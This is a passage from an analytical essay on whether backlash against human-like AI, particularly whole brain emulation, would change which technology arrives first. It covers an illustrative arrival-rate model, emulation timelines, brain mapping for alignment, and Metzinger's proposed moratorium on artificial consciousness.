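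Bradley and Saad apply the same argument to future language models, using an imaginary system called Antony. He has senses, a body, a working memory and the ability to learn from experience, but his mind is much less like a human's. People would be less confident that he had interests, and worse at recognising what would harm him, because he might suffer in ways that no human can imagine. Less human-like AI is therefore less likely to be harmed, but its makers are more likely to overlook any harm that does occur.

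Some of the remedies that Bradley and Saad tentatively suggest would affect human-like AI most. One is a tax set by multiplying two scores, one for how strongly a system shows signs of having interests and one for how badly its owner would be treating it if it had them. If both scores ran from 0 to 1, the owner of an emulation with scores of 0.9 and 0.5 would owe 45 percent of the maximum tax, while the owner of a simple program with scores of 0.1 and 0.5 would owe 5 percent. Another remedy is a ban on designs with the main signs of consciousness. An accurate emulation would have nearly all of these signs because it would copy a conscious brain. Concern for AI could therefore push developers towards less human-like systems even if nobody found emulation disgusting.

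## Would slowing one path change which arrives first?

Whole brain emulation might be safer than other advanced AI, but a backlash against emulation research would make the world less safe only if emulation had a real chance of arriving first. The other human-like technologies hardly raise this problem, because companion chatbots run on the same models as the rest of AI, and computers made of human neurons offer no clear advantage in alignment.

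### A model of two arrival dates

Suppose emulation arrives at a constant yearly rate *e*, and other advanced AI at a constant yearly rate *a*. At a rate of 0.15, a technology that hasn't arrived yet has about a 14 percent chance of arriving in the next year. In any short period, the chances of the two arrivals are in the ratio *e* to *a*, so emulation comes first with probability *e*/(*e* + *a*). The average wait for the first arrival is 1/(*e* + *a*) years.

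| Situation | *e* | *a* | Chance that emulation comes first | Average wait for the first arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI far ahead | 0.005 | 0.15 | 3.2% | 6.5 years |
| AI far ahead, backlash halves *e* | 0.0025 | 0.15 | 1.6% | 6.6 years |
| AI far ahead, backlash halves *a* | 0.005 | 0.075 | 6.3% | 12.5 years |
| Equal rates | 0.05 | 0.05 | 50% | 10 years |
| Equal rates, backlash halves *e* | 0.025 | 0.05 | 33% | 13.3 years |

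These rates are invented to illustrate how much the result depends on the starting position; they are not forecasts. When AI is far ahead, a backlash that halves the emulation rate lowers emulation's chance of coming first by 1.6 percentage points, and even a total ban could lower it by only 3.2. When the rates are equal, the same backlash lowers it by 17 points. When AI is far ahead, halving the AI rate has a much larger effect than halving the emulation rate, because it nearly doubles emulation's small chance of coming first and gives everyone six more years to work on alignment.

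Constant rates overstate emulation's chance of coming first. They give it the same chance of arriving next year as in 2050, although nobody could emulate a human brain next year. If emulation is instead impossible for 20 years and then arrives at the rate of 0.005, its chance of coming first falls from 3.2 percent to about 0.16 percent, because other AI has only a 5 percent chance of taking longer than 20 years. If a backlash also halved the AI rate, emulation's chance would rise to 1.4 percent, almost nine times as high. Slowing the competitor helps a technology that is decades away far more than a little extra support does.

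The model also leaves out where displaced money goes, but this hardly matters for emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts funding specifically for emulation in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, and worldwide spending on AI research and development at $100 billion to $200 billion. Moving an entire emulation budget of $30 million into AI would increase AI spending by at most 0.03 percent.

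More seriously, the model leaves out any effect the two rates may have on each other. Advanced AI could help researchers finish an emulation, and emulation research could help companies build other AI. The model also doesn't cover how safe either technology is, or whether a lead of a few months would be long enough to use.

### When emulation might arrive

Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) estimates more carefully when emulation might arrive. A project needs enough computing power at a price it can afford, a way to scan a whole brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. Nobody knows when each will be ready, so Sandberg simulated 100,000 random scenarios, with emulation arriving in each once the last requirement was ready. If emulation ever arrives, the model puts the chance that it does so by 2040 at 2.4 percent, by 2053 at 25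 percent and by 2064 at 50 percent.

Sandberg told readers to take these predictions with "a great deal of salt", because they rest on his own guesses, including that serious research on scanning whole brains would start within 30 years. An earlier version used different data on computer prices and had a median of 2059. In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, Robin Hanson objected that the earlier version assumed computing prices would soon stop falling, with most of the decline complete by about 2040.

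Computing power was the last requirement to arrive in 56 percent of Sandberg's scenarios. Researchers now worry more about getting the data. Max Schons, who led the 2025 report on the state of the field, wrote in Asimov Press that about 20,000 graphics processors could run a simple model of a human brain. Sandberg's dates are therefore still close to recent estimates, but the reasoning behind them is more outdated.

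Schons estimates that researchers could build the first human emulation by the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. He calls this optimistic. It assumes they first succeed with an animal with fewer than a million neurons, and he thinks the human version could take another 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts it a few decades away. Schons doubts that AI will shorten the schedule much, because technicians must still prepare and image real tissue, and chemistry limits the speed of many steps.

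He also expects the first human emulations to combine data from many people rather than copy one particular person. That weakens the safety argument for emulation, which depends on copying a decent person.

A few people have been much more hopeful. At the Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop, Robert McIntyre of the brain preservation company Nectome discussed uploading a human brain within five years and suggested scanning one could take a year and cost less than $100 million. More than three years later, nobody has mapped the wiring of even a whole mouse brain.

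Language models already write software and answer questions on almost any subject, while the most advanced emulation of a worm can crawl but can't learn. At the same workshop, Lisa Thiergart said she had shortened her forecast for dangerous AI from ten years to five. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* predicts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, and finds "essentially no overlap" with the forecasts for emulation. This is slightly too strong, since all of these dates are very uncertain. But emulation would probably come first only if its researchers were unusually lucky and the AI industry stalled. Funding on the AI industry's scale might change that, but nobody has offered it.

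Even an emulation that arrived first might not be much help. The same article estimates that running one would take 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, compared with about $200 an hour for a senior office worker. It also estimates that emulations would run at most about five times as fast as a person, because thousands of chips would have to exchange data at every step. That would be too slow to supervise other AI in the way supporters hope. These are rough estimates for current chips. Better hardware could make emulations cheaper and faster, but it would also improve the AI they are supposed to supervise.

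### How emulation research could speed up other AI

Nick Bostrom argued that brain emulation is coupled with brain-inspired AI, so progress on one tends to bring the other closer. He expected brain-inspired AI to come first because it is easier to build. Its developers can borrow a few principles of how brains learn and use ordinary software for the rest, whereas copying a particular person requires getting nearly everything in the brain right.

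Bostrom considered this a bad outcome because developers could succeed without really understanding what they had built. In The Conversation, he compared this to passing an exam by copying the answers instead of working them out. He also worried that if emulation came first, somebody would probably build other advanced AI later, so the world would have to survive two dangerous transitions instead of one. According to the summary of his book in *Superintelligence 27*, the second might be gentler, because fast and numerous emulations would already be there to manage it. But he thought promoting emulation made more sense if the two technologies were likely to arrive at about the same time, and current forecasts suggest they aren't.

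Some critics argue that emulation research does more harm than good. Emulation involves many separate problems, such as mapping the brain's wiring, modelling each type of neuron, and working out how connections change as a person learns. Researchers will solve some of these long before others. The safety benefit comes only when a copy is faithful enough to have human values, but AI companies could use partial results immediately. A project that solved 80 percent of the problems and then ran out of money might help those companies a great deal without producing a trustworthy emulation.

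Secrecy probably wouldn't prevent this, since the work needs many specialists for many years, and some would talk or change jobs. Researchers also couldn't avoid the danger by copying only the brain's fast electrical activity and leaving out how it learns. Such a copy might behave like a person for a minute, but it couldn't form lasting memories or learn new ideas, so it would be of little use, including for safety. If the critics are right, a backlash that ended emulation research would make the world safer, the opposite of what people fear.

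Historical evidence suggests that AI has gained little from neuroscience. An appendix to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, which the AI model Claude mostly wrote, counts neuroscience as a direct cause of only two of 20 major advances in AI: the original idea of a neural network and the convolutional networks first used to recognise images. The appendix estimates that neuroscience contributes about 3 percent of AI progress, and that $100 million for emulation would be about 7 percent of a year's relevant neuroscience spending. Multiplying the two gives about 0.2 percent of a year, so the investment would bring advanced AI forward by less than a day.

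The critics could still be right even if this calculation is correct. They worry about research that gets most of the way to an emulation, which no project has come close to doing. An average over past decades can't rule out one large discovery, such as how the brain learns from so few examples. But the calculation does suggest that today's small emulation projects do little harm, though they also do little to make emulation arrive first.

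### Mapping the brain for safety

Part of this research might help with safety even if nobody finishes an emulation. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, defends mapping the brain's wiring on these grounds. In Byrnes's theory, some parts of the brain, including the cortex, run large-scale learning methods, while other parts, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supply basic drives, including the social instincts that lead people to care about one another. An engineer who understood only how the brain learns might build a very capable AI without knowing how to make it compassionate. Byrnes therefore wants scientists to understand the drives first, preferably long before they understand the learning.

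He thinks a wiring map would help them do so. Connections in the cortex mostly record what an animal has already learned, much as the numbers inside a trained language model do, so mapping more of them would reveal little about the learning method. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialised circuits, and most researchers study them only when they matter for a disease, as the hunger circuits do for obesity. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne make a similar case for public investment. They point out that existing maps of small pieces of cortex leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. Mapping those structures could suggest better ways to reward AI systems during training.

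Byrnes would like emulation to come first but thinks this is unrealistic, because anyone who understood the brain well enough to emulate it could already build other brain-like AI. He thinks emulation might arrive at about the same time as other brain-like AI if scientists had a complete map of the human brain's wiring before they reached that understanding. In a later discussion with the net-harm argument's author, he agreed that organisations aiming at full human emulations were probably harmful and defended only the mapping.

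His case is plausible, but it depends on a theory of how the brain divides its work, and on future AI being enough like a brain for its developers to use the results. The research also has to succeed before advanced AI arrives. According to Asimov Press, an American programme aims to scan about one-thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse map by 2033. The hypothalamus is small, so researchers could map it sooner than a whole brain, but they would still need experiments to find out what each circuit does.

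A backlash against mind uploading might not affect brain mapping much. A laboratory can map a mouse's hypothalamus as research on obesity or anxiety without mentioning emulation. A backlash would do more damage if funders stopped supporting everything associated with emulation, including brain mapping.

### What people could do about it

Someone who thinks AI is arriving too fast might welcome stigma against all of it, since by Geoffrey Miller's argument stigma could deprive the whole field of staff and money. In the model, only this kind of backlash delays AI by much. But it would help only if it reached the richest companies in every country that could build advanced AI, and if people used the extra years to make AI safer. So far, local opposition to data centres has probably delayed only a few percent of the American capacity due in 2027, far too little to halve the speed of AI development.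 The stigma would also have to cover new kinds of AI. If the public condemned only language models, researchers with a different and perhaps more dangerous design could present it as the ethical alternative.

Supporters of emulation could try to protect their field by adopting ethical rules before the public demands them. At the Foresight Institute workshop, Sandberg urged researchers to consider ethics and security early. The workshop's report gives three conditions for speeding up emulation to make AI safer: AGI must not arrive very soon, a concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation significantly, and that effort must not create other serious risks. Protecting emulation from backlash makes strategic sense only under much the same conditions. This strategy also assumes that early rules would reassure people, but they might instead draw attention to a field that most voters have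 never heard of. Some rules may be worth adopting anyway. For example, treating an emulated mouse as if it can feel pain takes little effort, and the reason for doing so doesn't depend on which technology arrives first.

Accepting the delay requires fewer assumptions, mainly that people could still build emulations later if they turned out to be useful. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that, with AGI's help, researchers would need at least six months, and more likely over a year, to learn how neurons change over time, test the method on mice, and then scan a human brain. Each batch of laboratory neurons takes one to three months to mature, no matter how capable the AI is. But AGI could redo most of the earlier research, so spending an extra $100 million beforehand would save only about nine days, and a backlash that removed the same sum would presumably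 delay emulation by about as long.

Those days would matter most if governments had paused further AI development and were waiting for emulations. Suppose the pause has about a one in twelve chance of collapsing each month, and emulation takes twelve months. The pause then has about a 37 percent chance of lasting long enough. Finishing nine days earlier would raise that chance by less than one percentage point, and in the article's model, any other risk of collapse would make the gain smaller. Accepting the delay is therefore reasonable unless a backlash destroys far more than $100 million of research, or the skills researchers would need to restart it. People who want emulation for medicine or to survive death might still object, because its value to them doesn't depend on beating AI.

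The remaining response is to restrict research for the sake of the beings it might create. *Artificial Suffering* (Metzinger, 2021) proposes a global ban until 2050 on research that "directly aims at or knowingly risks the emergence of artificial consciousness". Metzinger argues that nobody should risk a large increase in suffering without very good reasons, and conscious machines could one day outnumber people. Nobody can calculate the risk without a good theory of consciousness or suffering, which does not yet exist, and Metzinger considers it unethical to take such a risk when the result might be irreversible.

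Metzinger wants governments to fund research on artificial suffering during the moratorium, and then to lift, extend or narrow the ban according to what scientists learn. He suggests four conditions that any suffering system must meet, including being conscious and having a conscious model of itself. If engineers could reliably prevent any one of these conditions, they could rule out suffering. He admits that the research needed to understand suffering might produce the first machine that suffers.

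Supporters of the ban must assume that machines could become conscious, that preventing suffering matters more than the benefits they would forgo, and that countries would comply. They must also decide what counts as knowingly taking a risk. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) calls the proposal unsound as formulated and says it rests on a category error. A critic who thinks machine consciousness is unlikely might still accept some restrictions as a precaution.

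Metzinger's proposed ban covers any artificial system, human-like or alien, if its developers know they risk making it conscious. It is less clear whether the ban would cover living neurons on a chip. But if governments let companies decide for themselves whether their language models qualify, the ban might in practice apply mainly to emulation, the most obvious candidate for consciousness.
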